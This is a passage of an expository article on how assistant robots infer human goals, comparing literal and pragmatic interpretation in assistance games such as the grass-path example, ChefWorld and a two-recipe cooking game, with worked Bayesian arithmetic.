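# Literal and pragmatic interpretation of human actions and instructions by AI collaborators when the human does not know the robot is uncertain

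## Literal and pragmatic readings, and what it means for a human to be unaware of the robot's uncertainty

When a person shares a task with a robot or hands it to a software assistant (researchers in this field tend to call both robots), she usually knows her goal, but the robot usually has to infer it from what she does or says. A literal robot interprets her actions or words as if she were simply pursuing the goal, without regard to what the robot learns. A pragmatic robot interprets them as if she had chosen them partly to inform the robot.

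*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented at a conference in 2016) uses the example of cooking a chicken. A cook on her own washes her hands after touching the raw meat and carries on. A cook with a complete novice beside her makes sure he sees her wash them, because she wants him to learn that raw chicken must not touch the other food. If a robot takes the novice's place and the cook is showing it what to do, the robot can reasonably conclude that the steps she emphasizes matter and that the ones she rushes matter less. If she is only making dinner, the robot can't safely assume that rushed steps matter less, because she may rush the hand-washing out of habit.

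The pragmatic reading therefore depends on whether the human knows that the robot is uncertain, and the robot may not know whether she does. A person who is unaware that the robot is unsure of her goal will not make a special effort to show it, and a robot that assumes she is doing so will see signals in her behaviour that she did not intend. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, argue that the literal reading is safer when the robot cannot tell whether the human is deliberately making her goal clear. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, answer that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, and so leaves them more control over the outcome, even if its assumption about them is wrong.

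### Belief, Bayes' rule and the literal robot

Milli and Dragan illustrate the problem with a case small enough to compute by hand. A robot watches a human walk to her destination, which she can reach by the pavement or across the grass. It already knows that the pavement is fine. It does not know whether the grass is allowed. Say that it starts by giving the two possibilities a probability of 1/2 each. Those probabilities are its belief, and every action it sees changes them by Bayes' rule:

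$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{action}) = \frac{P(\text{action} \mid \text{goal})\,P(\text{goal})}{\sum_{\text{goal}'} P(\text{action} \mid \text{goal}')\,P(\text{goal}')}$$

A goal becomes more probable if the action was more likely under that goal than under its rivals. Here the goal is the rule about the grass, which she knows and the robot does not. The term $P(\text{action} \mid \text{goal})$ is the robot's model of how a person with that goal behaves. Literal and pragmatic robots update their beliefs in the same way and differ only in this model.

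The literal robot assumes the human takes any good route. If the grass is allowed, both routes are equally good and she picks each half the time. If it is forbidden, she takes the pavement. The robot starts with a belief of 1/2 that the grass is allowed, then sees her take the pavement. The weight on "allowed" is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 and the weight on "forbidden" is 1/2 × 1 = 1/2, so the belief that the grass is allowed falls to (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3. Her choice is only mild evidence that the grass is forbidden, because she would have taken the pavement half the time even if the grass were allowed. Had she crossed the grass, the belief would have risen to 1.

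This is a small example of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that scores what happens, and looks for behaviour that scores well. IRL infers the reward function from behaviour. It usually assumes that the person acts as an expert working alone would. Since people make mistakes, many versions instead model her as Boltzmann-rational, meaning that she picks an action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q)$, where $Q$ measures how well the action will serve her goal. At β = 0 she acts at random. If one of two actions has a $Q$ one point higher than the other, she is about 2.7 times as likely to pick it at β = 1 and about 20 times as likely at β = 3.

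The β that the robot assumes, which sets how much noise it expects in the human's actions, strongly affects what she can teach it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reports simulations in which a literal robot was easiest to teach when it expected a moderate amount of noise. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing. If it expected near-perfect behaviour, too many goals predicted the same path, so the human's actions could not show the robot which goal was the right one.

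### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in using IRL to build a helpful robot. First, a robot that watches someone get coffee every morning and adopts her reward function will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot learn her reward function and maximise reward for her. The second flaw is harder to fix. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps, show where the backup supplies are and let the learner practise, even if the first results are bad. Standard IRL doesn't allow for any of this.

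Their answer was the assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the state $s$, both their actions, and a parameter θ that represents the goal. Only the human sees θ. Both know how probable each θ was at the start, and each sees what the other does. Because they share the reward, the human benefits from what the robot learns, so she can have a reason to teach it even though the rules of the game don't mention teaching.

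Choosing an action that teaches the robot can benefit the human even when that action is worth less to her on its own. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, she makes two items of office supplies, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. On her own turn, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00. But if she makes two staples, a literal robot infers only that θ is below 0.5, uses the average of 0.25 and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that she should make one of each for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. If she ignored the robot's learning, she would do so only at exactly 0.5.

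Making one of each at θ = 0.49 is a pedagogic action, meaning that she chooses it partly to show the robot what the goal is. Walking on the grass can also be pedagogic, and in that case the human gives up nothing by doing it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this "zero-cost pedagogy" and state that not every assistance game offers it.

### How a pragmatic robot reads the same walk

Suppose the person on the path is a teacher who expects the robot to read her actions literally. If the grass is allowed, both routes suit her equally, but crossing the grass will make the robot certain that it is allowed, while taking the pavement will leave the robot's probability of that at 1/3. She therefore always crosses the grass. If the grass is forbidden, she takes the pavement.

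The pragmatic robot assumes that people behave like this teacher, who never takes the pavement when the grass is allowed. $P(\text{pavement} \mid \text{allowed})$ is therefore 0, so after seeing a walk on the pavement, the robot assigns probability 0 to the grass being allowed. The literal robot assigns 1/3 after the same walk.

The idea comes from the study of language, where a listener considers why the speaker chose those words and not others. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, give the example of a friend who says he ate some of the pizza in the refrigerator. This is literally true even if he ate all of it, but you conclude that some is left because otherwise he would have said "all". The pragmatic robot draws the same kind of inference from the pavement.

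The teacher could then allow for a pragmatic robot, the robot could allow for that teacher, and so on. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) solve for the point at which the two sides agree.

### Three things she may or may not know

A person who crosses a lawn to show a robot something has to know that the robot is uncertain and have some idea of how it will interpret the action. It also helps to know what the robot currently believes. People can have any of these kinds of knowledge without the others, at least in part, and "aware of the robot's uncertainty" strictly covers only knowing that the robot is uncertain.

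A person who lacks even that is oblivious, though papers describe this obliviousness in slightly different ways. In the literal reading as Fisac and colleagues describe it, she behaves as if the robot already knew the objective. The expert of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acts as if no robot existed. *Communication in Action*, by Ho and colleagues, describes someone "oblivious to the fact that anyone may be observing her". These people can behave differently. Someone making coffee who thinks the robot knows the plan may start the grinder and wait for the robot to bring the milk, while someone who ignores the robot fetches the milk herself. But none of them picks an action for what it will teach, and they all behave the same way on the path across the grass.

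In the assistance game, the human can easily work out what the robot currently believes. She knows the starting probabilities and has seen every action, so she can apply Bayes' rule herself, provided she also knows which theory of human behaviour the robot uses. Outside the game, nobody can observe a robot's belief directly. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge this. They assume that she can compute the belief or infer it from the robot's actions, and they model her errors as random noise in her choices.

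The errors may well be less random than that. In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) had people teach a card-sorting rule to a software learner that commented on its progress. Everyone knew that the learner did not yet have the rule. The researchers gave one version of the learner a model of two biases. The first affects what the teacher thinks the learner infers from a card. If she has a colour rule in mind, she keeps placing cards in the rule's colours and never plays the ones that would eliminate shape or number. The second affects how she interprets the learner's replies, because she expects to hear the rule she is teaching and so hears progress toward it. When this learner detected a mismatch between what it believed and what the teacher seemed to think it believed, it would say, for example, that she seemed to want it to know that the rule concerned shape,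 but that colour was still possible. Across 30 participants, the cards that followed these remarks were more informative than those that followed two-part comments from learners without the model. However, sessions did not become reliably quicker, and the evidence that people held wrong beliefs about the learner is indirect, since it comes from which cards they chose and how their choices changed after the remarks.

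Knowing that the robot is uncertain is different from knowing how it will interpret an action. Fisac and colleagues imagine a human who can press a blue button or a red one to ask for a blue or a red object. Pressing blue for blue seems natural, but if she thinks the robot takes the blue button as a request for the red object, she should press blue when she wants red. This works as long as the robot does interpret the button that way. If she is wrong about how it interprets the buttons, she may press the wrong one even though she knows that the robot is uncertain and exactly what it believes.

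### Awareness without teaching

Even if she knows all this, she may not teach. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho and colleagues tested this directly by having 59 people move through a small grid to one of three possible goals. Half earned a bonus for reaching the goal. The rest earned a bonus based on how well a partner, who did not know where the reward was, did after seeing their moves. For two of the goals, one route distinguished the true goal from the others more clearly than the alternative routes did. People with a partner to inform took the clearer route on an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for people without one.

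The difference is real, but both results are a problem for a pragmatic robot. People who knew that someone was learning from them, and whose pay depended on it, left out the signal on nearly four trials in ten, perhaps because it felt unnecessary when reaching the goal already identified it. When there was nobody to inform, people still gave the signal by accident on about a third of trials. The same researchers ran a second task that offered richer ways to teach. Milli and Dragan reanalysed its data and found that a model of pedagogic behaviour was the better fit for only 70.0% of the people told to teach.

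One reason is that the loss from signaling can outweigh the benefit. At θ = 0.3, for example, the human in the office-supplies case should just make two staples. Ho and colleagues make the general point in *Communication in Action* that getting something done and getting it understood are separate goals that can conflict. The human may also see no need for a signal because she misjudges what the robot already believes, or she may not notice that a clearer action is available.

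This affects what counts as a mistake by the robot. The pragmatic robot makes an assumption about how the woman acts, and her awareness of its uncertainty is only one of the conditions for that assumption to hold. If she knows the robot is watching and unsure but takes the pavement out of habit, she misleads it just as she would if she were unaware.

### The four pairings, with prices

A human can be oblivious or pedagogic and a robot can be literal or pragmatic, which makes four possible pairs. A pair is matched when the robot's assumption about the human is correct, so a literal robot matches an oblivious human and a pragmatic robot matches a pedagogic one. In the mismatched pairs, a literal robot infers too little from a pedagogic human's behaviour, and a pragmatic robot infers too much from an oblivious human's.

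A literal robot can still gain from being taught. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that watched a path across a map and then had to act alone, and they repeated this for 500 randomly drawn reward functions. In the example they illustrate, the expert's path went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that spot was. An instructive path visited both good areas and gave the robot a much more accurate picture of the rewards on the map. Across all 500 reward functions, the instructive paths did better on every measure, even though the robot still assumed it was watching an expert.

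Comparing the mismatches requires numerical penalties, which Milli and Dragan's grass example does not have, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the robot must determine whether the grass is allowed. A wrong guess loses 10 points, but the robot can instead ask the human, which loses 2 points and reveals the truth. The totals below are simple arithmetic on these penalties.

After a walk on the grass, neither robot has any doubt, and the penalty is 0. After a walk on the pavement, the literal robot assigns a probability of 1/3 to "allowed". Guessing "forbidden" would carry an average penalty of 10 × 1/3, or about 3.3, so it asks instead, for a penalty of 2. The pragmatic robot assigns a probability of 0 to "allowed", so it guesses "forbidden" without asking.

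An oblivious human takes the pavement three times in four, always when the grass is forbidden and half the time when it is allowed. The literal robot asks a question each time she does, so its average loss is 3/4 × 2 = 1.5. The pragmatic robot is wrong when she takes the pavement even though the grass is allowed, which happens one time in four, so its average loss is 1/4 × 10 = 2.5. A pedagogic human takes the pavement only when the grass is forbidden, which is half the time. The literal robot then asks an unnecessary question, for an average loss of 1, while the pragmatic robot is always right.

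| Human | Robot | Pair | After a walk on the pavement | Expected cost (own arithmetic, invented prices) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | Literal | Matched | Belief 1/3, asks | 1.5 |
| Oblivious | Pragmatic | Mismatched | Belief 0, guesses "forbidden" | 2.5 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | Mismatched | Belief 1/3, asks | 1 |
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | Matched | Belief 0, guesses "forbidden" | 0 |

From cheapest to dearest, this is the order that Milli and Dragan prove for games with a common payoff in general, given some assumptions about how each side adapts to the other. The literal robot's mistake is an unnecessary question. The pragmatic robot's is a confident error, and it has no reason to look for it, since a belief of exactly 0 is one that Bayes' rule can never raise. (Boltzmann noise softens this in practice by leaving a small number in place of the zero.)

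The order alone does not determine which robot to build. With these penalties, choosing the wrong robot adds exactly 1 to the loss in either case. If the person is oblivious, the pragmatic robot loses 2.5 and the literal robot 1.5. If she is teaching, the literal robot loses 1 and the pragmatic robot 0. The literal robot therefore has the lower average loss if fewer than half of the people it meets are teaching, and the pragmatic robot does if more than half are. This break-even point depends heavily on the penalty for asking a question. If the penalty is 1, about 78% of people must be teaching for the pragmatic robot to match the literal one. If it is 3, about 14% is enough. Above 3.3, the literal robot also guesses "forbidden" instead of asking, so the two robots act the same way and have the same loss.

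## ChefWorld: a simulated kitchen in which the pragmatic pair succeeds twice as often

The penalties in the grass example are invented, so we can't use them to tell how much a pragmatic reading would help in a longer task. In 2017, Fisac and colleagues calculated how often each of the two matched pairs cooked the right meal in a simulated kitchen called ChefWorld.

The kitchen has three foods. Spinach can be raw or chopped, tomatoes can be raw, chopped or puréed, and bread can be raw, sliced or toasted. A recipe is a target state for all three. For example, soup requires puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach. The human and the robot can both slice and chop, but only the robot can purée or toast, so the human cannot make soup without it. The pair earns a reward only for the meal she has in mind. If both work on the same food at once, they receive a large penalty (for an injury, say)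 and the game ends. She cannot or will not tell the robot what she wants, so it has to infer this from what she does with the food.

### Solving for both sides at once

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already shown that the best pair of strategies for an assistance game is the solution to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem in which the planner cannot see everything that matters and must act on its beliefs. Their result requires two perfectly rational players who can agree on their strategies before the game starts. People make mistakes, and they rarely agree on strategies with a robot in advance.

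Without that agreement, each side has to keep allowing for what the other believes, with no obvious place to stop. Fisac and colleagues addressed this by adapting a model of human teaching from *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014). In that model, a teacher picks examples that will lead the learner to the truth, and the learner takes into account that she picked them for that purpose. The solution is a pair of behaviours, each of which is right given the other. Fisac and colleagues changed only the goal, from helping the learner learn to getting dinner made. The cook therefore informs the robot only as far as doing so helps with dinner.

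In each turn the human sees what the robot is starting to do before she commits herself. Write $s$ for the state of the kitchen, $b$ for the robot's belief, $h$ for the human's action, $r$ for the robot's, and θ for the meal she wants. $Q_\theta(s, b, h, r)$ is then the best result the pair can expect if she does $h$ and the robot does $r$ while believing $b$. Her choice is Boltzmann-rational:

$$P_\theta(h \mid s, b, r) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q_\theta(s, b, h, r)\big)$$

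This resembles the noisy expert in ordinary IRL, except that the IRL expert's $Q$ does not depend on $b$. Here, an action can be worth more to the human because of what the robot will believe afterwards.

The robot then applies Bayes' rule, with her choice rule as its model of her:

$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\, P_\theta(h \mid s, b, r)$$

It cannot see θ, so it picks the action with the best average result over the meals she might want and the actions she might take:

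$$r^* = \arg\max_{r} \sum_{\theta} b(\theta) \sum_{h} P_\theta(h \mid s, b, r)\, Q_\theta(s, b, h, r)$$

What remains is $Q$ itself, which is the reward now, $R_\theta$, plus the discounted value of the next turn (primes mark the next turn, and γ is the discount):

$$Q_\theta(s, b, h, r) = R_\theta(s, h, r) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[Q_\theta(s', b', h', r')\big]$$

The first two equations are difficult to solve because each depends on the other. The value of an action to the human depends on what the robot will conclude from it. The robot's conclusion depends on how likely she was to take that action under each recipe, which depends on the action's value to her.

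A simplified kitchen with invented numbers shows how this can settle. The robot starts out 90% sure that the human wants salad, and she can either add spinach or wait. She always waits if she wants soup, but can do either if she wants salad, because the robot can add the spinach itself. The value of each action is the probability that the robot then assigns to the meal she wants, and β is 5.

A literal robot assumes that a human who wants salad waits half the time, so after a wait its belief in salad is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.1), or 82%. Suppose the human knows this. Adding spinach would make the robot certain of salad and is worth 1 to her, while waiting is worth 0.82, so at β = 5 she waits only 29% of the time. If the robot expects this, its belief in salad after a wait drops to 72%. Waiting is then worth less to a human who wants salad, so she waits less often, and the robot's belief after a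 wait falls further. This repeats until she waits about 1% of the time and the robot's belief in salad after a wait is about 8%. This is a fixed point, where neither has a reason to change, and in the full game Fisac and colleagues call it the pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium.

With β = 1, the same process ends close to where it started. She waits 45% of the time, and the robot still assigns salad an 80% probability after she waits. Her choices are too noisy for a pragmatic robot to infer much from them.

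The real calculation has to cover every state of the kitchen and every belief, over many turns. Fisac and colleagues use value iteration, which starts with a guess at $Q$, applies the four equations to get a better one, and repeats until the numbers stop changing.

### The wait in the second turn

The illustration has two recipes. The human wants soup, but the robot starts out confident that she wants salad. She does nothing in the second turn.

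The literal robot reasons that someone who wanted salad and thought the robot knew it might well wait for the robot to add the spinach, so it treats her waiting as weak evidence against salad. It remains confident that she wants salad, and she doesn't get her soup. The pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad and knew the robot was watching for clues would have strongly preferred to add spinach. She didn't add any, so it concludes that she wants soup, and they finish the recipe.

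The whole difference in outcome comes from how the robot interprets the human's actions, which are the same in both versions. Bad planning does not explain the literal robot's failure, because Fisac and colleagues gave it a full POMDP formulation too, and it still got the meal wrong.

The illustration leaves out a consequence of this. If her actions are the same either way, the pragmatic robot will also make soup for an oblivious human who wants soup and happens to wait. But it will fail an oblivious human who wants salad and happens to wait, as she does half the time in the stripped-down kitchen. If nine in ten cooks there want salad and all of them are oblivious, 82% of the waits come from cooks who want salad. The pragmatic robot would put the figure at 8%, abandoning a correct belief because it mistakes waiting for a deliberate signal.

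### Four recipes

Fisac and colleagues also solved the game for four recipes that the robot initially considered equally likely. The table gives the share of games in which the pair cooked the meal the human wanted, for three levels of β and for a human who never errs. The gaps are the differences between these shares.

| Human's reliability | Oblivious human, literal robot (IRL) | Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot | Gap |
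|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| β = 2.5 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| β = 5 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Fully rational | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

The pragmatic pair succeeds about twice as often at β = 5 and nearly twice as often at β = 2.5. At β = 1 it barely does better, and both pairs are close to the one-in-four success rate that a robot would get by picking a recipe at random and cooking it without mishap. The stripped-down kitchen suggests that this is because the human's signals are less informative when the human sends them less reliably.

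In the bottom row, the human makes no mistakes and the literal robot's assumption about her is true, yet they still fail in 29% of games. This is probably because several recipes share their early steps, so a human who ignores the robot can spend her first turns on actions from which it learns very little.

The values in the β column can't be matched to real people. β multiplies the reward, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves the human's behaviour unchanged, and β = 5 in this kitchen does not correspond to any particular level of human competence. An earlier version of the paper reports different figures for four recipes, 86% against 15%. The direction is the same, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact size of the gap.

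### What 46% against 97% does not measure

The 51-point difference in the β = 5 row reflects changes in both the human and the robot, so it can't be credited to the pragmatic robot alone. In the literal pair, the human ignores what the robot learns, and the robot assumes that she does. In the pragmatic pair, she takes the robot's learning into account, and the robot assumes this too. Some of the improvement comes from her better signals and some from the robot's better interpretation of them, but the table doesn't show how much comes from each.

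ChefWorld includes neither of the mismatched pairs that Milli and Dragan compare, so it can't separate the effect of the human from the effect of the robot. The 46% therefore doesn't measure how often a pragmatic robot would succeed with someone who doesn't know that it is uncertain. That rate could be higher, since the robot may draw the right conclusion by luck, as it would with the oblivious soup-lover, or lower, if the robot keeps mistaking ordinary cooking for signals. Measuring it requires changing the human while keeping the robot the same, which *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) did a year later in a similar cooking game.

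The simulation also favours the pragmatic robot by giving it an accurate model of the human. The simulated human follows the first equation exactly, and the robot's update uses that same equation with the same β. The robot therefore knows that she is signalling, how she decides what to signal, and how often she slips. Fisac and colleagues write that their work shows value alignment to be possible "not just in theory, but also in practice", on the grounds that the model of the human comes from cognitive science. But the evidence for that model comes from people who were teaching or learning, so it supports the claim that people can teach in this way when they set out to teach. ChefWorld doesn't test whether people also do this while making soup, because its human is simulated.

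### More than one code can be an equilibrium

Even a matched pair, in which the human wants to signal and the robot expects her to, can fail because the equations may have more than one solution.

The red and blue buttons are the clearest case. Pressing blue to ask for the blue object and pressing blue to ask for the red one are both equilibria, because once the pair shares either code, neither side can do better by changing alone. But if the human follows one code and the robot follows the other, it hands her the wrong object every time, even though she knows it is uncertain, it knows she is signalling, and both are fully rational. Value iteration will return one of the codes, but the human cannot learn which one from the calculation.

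ChefWorld is less exposed to this problem than the buttons are, because its actions affect the dish. Spinach belongs in salad and not in soup, so a code in which adding spinach meant "soup" would spoil the soup. Waiting could more easily be given different meanings. In the illustration, it means "soup" only because someone who wanted salad could have done something more useful.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use this link between actions and the task to choose among codes. They treat the problem as one of finding a Schelling focal point, an option that people settle on without talking because it stands out, such as noon for a meeting with no agreed time. Their focal point is the behaviour of a human working alone. The robot first predicts what she would do if she ignored it, then how a literal robot would interpret those actions, and then how she would act if she expected that interpretation.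 It uses the last prediction to interpret what she actually does. Each step builds on the one before, so the code is based on ordinary behaviour.

This cannot help with the buttons if they only send a message. A human who ignored the robot would have no reason to prefer either button, so the literal robot would learn nothing from her choice and the layers above it would have nothing to build on. Something outside the task, such as matching colours, has to distinguish them.

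Robots that learn their strategies by practice face a version of the same problem. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) studies a kitchen in which two players must agree on one of three salads without talking. Any of the three will do, but each needs an ingredient from each player's side. The paper distinguishes conventions about the task, such as which salad to make, from arbitrary signalling codes unrelated to it. Agents that train together often develop such codes, which work well between them but fail with anyone new.

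Their remedy is to train in layers and never let two learners practise together. The researchers first write simple partners by hand, with no signalling code in them. A second set of agents learns to work with those partners and then stops learning. The robot learns last, with this second set. Since these agents no longer change, the robot can't invent a private code with them, and Biswas and colleagues prove that no such code arises under their assumptions. In a study with 25 people, the resulting robots succeeded more often than the alternatives, and people found them more responsive.

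Both remedies start from a human who is not signalling. A pragmatic robot is liable to misread this oblivious human's behaviour, but starting from such a human also gives the robot's interpretation a definite meaning.

### Knowing the robot's belief, and the cost of computing it

In the equations, the human's choice depends on the robot's belief $b$. The soup-lover's wait is informative because she knows that the robot expects salad and picks her action to correct it. Assuming that she can estimate this belief from the robot's actions seems reasonable in ChefWorld if the robot reaches for the spinach. Estimating it is harder if the robot stands still, or if its first action would suit two recipes equally well. Nine years later, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still assume that both players know the robot's starting belief.

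Computation is the other limit. Fisac calls the approach tractable in a short account in *Great Innovative Ideas*, but he and his colleagues are more cautious in the paper. They say that reducing the game to a POMDP does not make it tractable in general, because POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, which puts them among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. The reduction does let researchers use the many approximate methods that already exist for large POMDPs.

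Planning over beliefs takes much more computation as the number of recipes grows. For the two-recipe game, Malik and colleagues divided the range of possible beliefs into a finite grid. With two recipes the belief is a single number, so a grid in steps of one percentage point has 101 entries. An equally fine grid has 176,851 entries for four recipes and about 4 trillion for ten, and each entry needs its own value for every state of the kitchen. Malik and colleagues add that the grid method is not guaranteed to find the best strategy. Their own method is exponentially faster than solving the original POMDP, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still judge planning over beliefs too slow for a robot to do while it works, and turn to a special class of games that can be solved in a single step.

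The largest assistance game so far is in *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which trained an assistant to help build houses in Minecraft. The number of possible goals exceeds $10^{400}$, compared with about ten or fewer in most earlier work. *AssistanceZero* first built a model of how people build, then froze it and trained the assistant to be the best possible partner for that model, rather than looking for a fixed point. In simulation, the modelled human completed about 71% of the house alone, using 200 building actions. With the assistant, the pair completed about 80%, and the human used 158.

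Keeping the human model fixed removes the circularity, because her behaviour no longer depends on how the assistant will interpret it. It also removes the choice between codes, because her actions depend on the house she wants and what is already built, not on what the assistant believes, so she never chooses a block to correct a belief. The assistant still learns to infer a lot from her actions. When it has built the walls too high and she breaks one block, it infers the right height and removes the other excess blocks. But it learned to make these inferences from the modelled human's habits, so they will help a real person only to the extent that she shares those habits.

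## The recipe game: what happens when the human does not signal

In 2018, Malik and colleagues built a cooking game similar to ChefWorld and tested each kind of simulated human with each kind of robot, including the mismatched pairs that ChefWorld leaves out.

In each turn, the human and the robot can each prepare one portion of one ingredient, or do nothing. A sandwich takes one portion of meat and two of bread. Tomato soup takes one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. The pair scores 1 for the meal the human wants and 0 for anything else. The human can't tell the robot which meal she wants.

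### Planning around her best reply

In the POMDP of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the planner chooses a decision rule for the human, which lists what she will do for each recipe she might want ("bread if it's a sandwich, tomatoes if it's soup"). She has four actions, because she can choose one of three ingredients or wait. With four recipes, there are 4⁴ = 256 decision rules, and the planner has to consider each one with each of the robot's four actions.

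Most of those rules are silly, and Malik and colleagues found a way to skip them. While planning, the computer always has some candidate plan for the robot in hand, including how the robot will respond to each thing the human might do. She knows the recipe. That is enough to work out her best action directly:

$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a^H} \sum_{s'} T(s, a^H, a^R, s')\, \alpha_{v(a^H)}(s')$$

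Here σ is the robot's plan, which consists of an action $a^R$ now and a follow-up plan $v(a^H)$ for each human action $a^H$. $\alpha_\sigma(s)$ is the value of that plan in state $s$, which includes the recipe, and $T$ is the probability of each next state. The max represents the human's choice and replaces the search over 256 rules. The planner now considers 4 options at each step instead of 1,024, and the answer is still optimal. In a version with two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the modified one took 0.11 seconds.

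The change also let the researchers drop the assumption that she never errs. They could replace the max with an average over her actions, weighted by any choice rule that depends on each action's value to her, such as the Boltzmann rule. They used this to simulate humans who make mistakes and robots that expect those mistakes.

### A sandwich or a soup

Suppose the robot thinks the two recipes are equally likely. It starts with meat, which both need, and watches what the human makes in the same turn.

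An oblivious human works as if she were alone in the kitchen. If she wants soup, all three ingredients are useful to her, so she picks each a third of the time. If she wants a sandwich, only meat and bread are useful, and she picks each half the time. Say she makes bread. The literal robot, which has the right model of her, updates as follows:

$$P(\text{soup} \mid \text{bread}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac13}{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac13 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12} = \frac{2}{5}$$

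The robot draws the same conclusion if the human makes meat. This case is also awkward because the robot has just made the only portion of meat that either recipe needs, though a human who ignores the robot may make a second. The robot can identify the recipe for certain only if she makes tomatoes, which she does in one soup game out of three.

If the pair has only two turns, the robot can't wait for better evidence. Soup takes four portions, the most two cooks can make in that time. If they make one portion of meat and one of bread in the first turn, soup needs tomatoes from both of them in the second, while a sandwich needs only one more portion of bread. The literal robot helps make the sandwich because it gives the sandwich a probability of 3/5 and soup 2/5, so a human who wanted soup doesn't get it.

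A pedagogic human makes tomatoes in the first turn if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Malik and colleagues call doing nothing here pure signalling, because someone cooking alone would only lose time by waiting. In a two-turn game with a partner, waiting does no harm, since a sandwich takes three portions and the pair can make four. The robot sees her wait and infers that she wants a sandwich, because she would have made tomatoes for soup. Both then make bread in the second turn.

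They explain the wait by saying that making an ingredient would be more likely to confuse the robot. That is true of a literal robot, but if the robot knows that everyone who wants soup makes tomatoes, making bread should signal a sandwich just as clearly as waiting does, and the pair can still make the right portions. The pair therefore has two equally good codes for a sandwich, one that uses the wait and one that uses bread, and the planner happened to return the first. This matters when the robot works with someone who uses neither code.

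### When she makes bread and the robot expected tomatoes or a wait

An oblivious human might make bread in the first turn while working with a pragmatic robot that has learned the first code. The robot's model gives that action a probability of 0 whether she wants soup or a sandwich, so Bayes' rule gives 0/0, which is undefined.

The grass example went wrong in a different way. There the pragmatic robot reached a definite conclusion that could be false. Here it has no conclusion, and somebody has to supply one. (If the planner had returned the bread code, the robot would be back in the grass example, with a belief in soup of exactly 0.)

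Game theorists call this the problem of beliefs off the equilibrium path, where "the path" is what players do if they follow the solution. The usual definition of equilibrium in games like this requires the robot to hold some belief after a surprising move, but allows any belief. Refinements of the definition narrow the choice according to which kind of player could have hoped to gain from the move. They don't help with the bread, because a human who follows the code gets the right meal whichever one she wants, so neither kind of human can gain by departing from it.

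A more practical fix is to assume that she sometimes slips. Every action then has a nonzero probability under every recipe, so Bayes' rule always gives a result, though the result depends on the slips assumed. The figures below are simple arithmetic for the two-turn game, counting the right meal as 1 and the wrong one as 0 and ignoring slips in the second turn.

| What the robot assumes about her | Belief in soup after bread |
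|---|---|
| She ignores the robot (the literal reading) | 40% |
| She follows the code and never slips | Undefined |
| She follows the code but now and then picks an action at random | 50% |
| She is Boltzmann-rational (β = 5), and the robot's plan after bread is a sandwich | 1% |
| She is Boltzmann-rational (β = 5), and the robot's plan after bread is soup | 99% |

Random slips are equally likely whatever the human wants, so the robot keeps its starting belief when she chooses bread. With Boltzmann slips, people make worse mistakes less often. If the robot is going to respond to bread with a sandwich, bread is a good choice for someone who wants a sandwich and a very bad one for someone who wants soup, so the robot can be nearly certain that she wants a sandwich. If it is going to respond with soup, it can be nearly certain, by the same reasoning, that she wants soup.

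Both of these are fixed points, and with an even prior they lead to the right meal equally often for a human who follows the rule. Assuming Boltzmann noise therefore keeps the robot from dividing 0 by 0 but doesn't determine what bread means. A slight initial lean toward one recipe would decide it. More noise makes the robot less certain. At β = 1, if it responds to bread with a sandwich, its belief in soup is 32%, close to the literal robot's 40%.

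Oblivious humans behave differently. Of those who make bread, 60% want a sandwich and 40% want soup. So after seeing bread, a robot that is 99% sure of a sandwich is wrong 40% of the time, and one that is 99% sure of soup is wrong 60% of the time.

Yet the robot that is sure of a sandwich does no worse here than the literal robot, because the literal robot also makes a sandwich. The literal robot's uncertainty helped it in the grass example because it could ask a question. It can't ask questions in the recipe game, and there is little else an uncertain robot can do in two turns.

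### Sixteen pairings

Malik and colleagues first compared the two matched pairs, using three ingredients and a varying number of recipes. The pragmatic pair always cooked the right meal, while the literal pair failed up to 50% of the time. As in ChefWorld, both the human and the robot differ between the two pairs.

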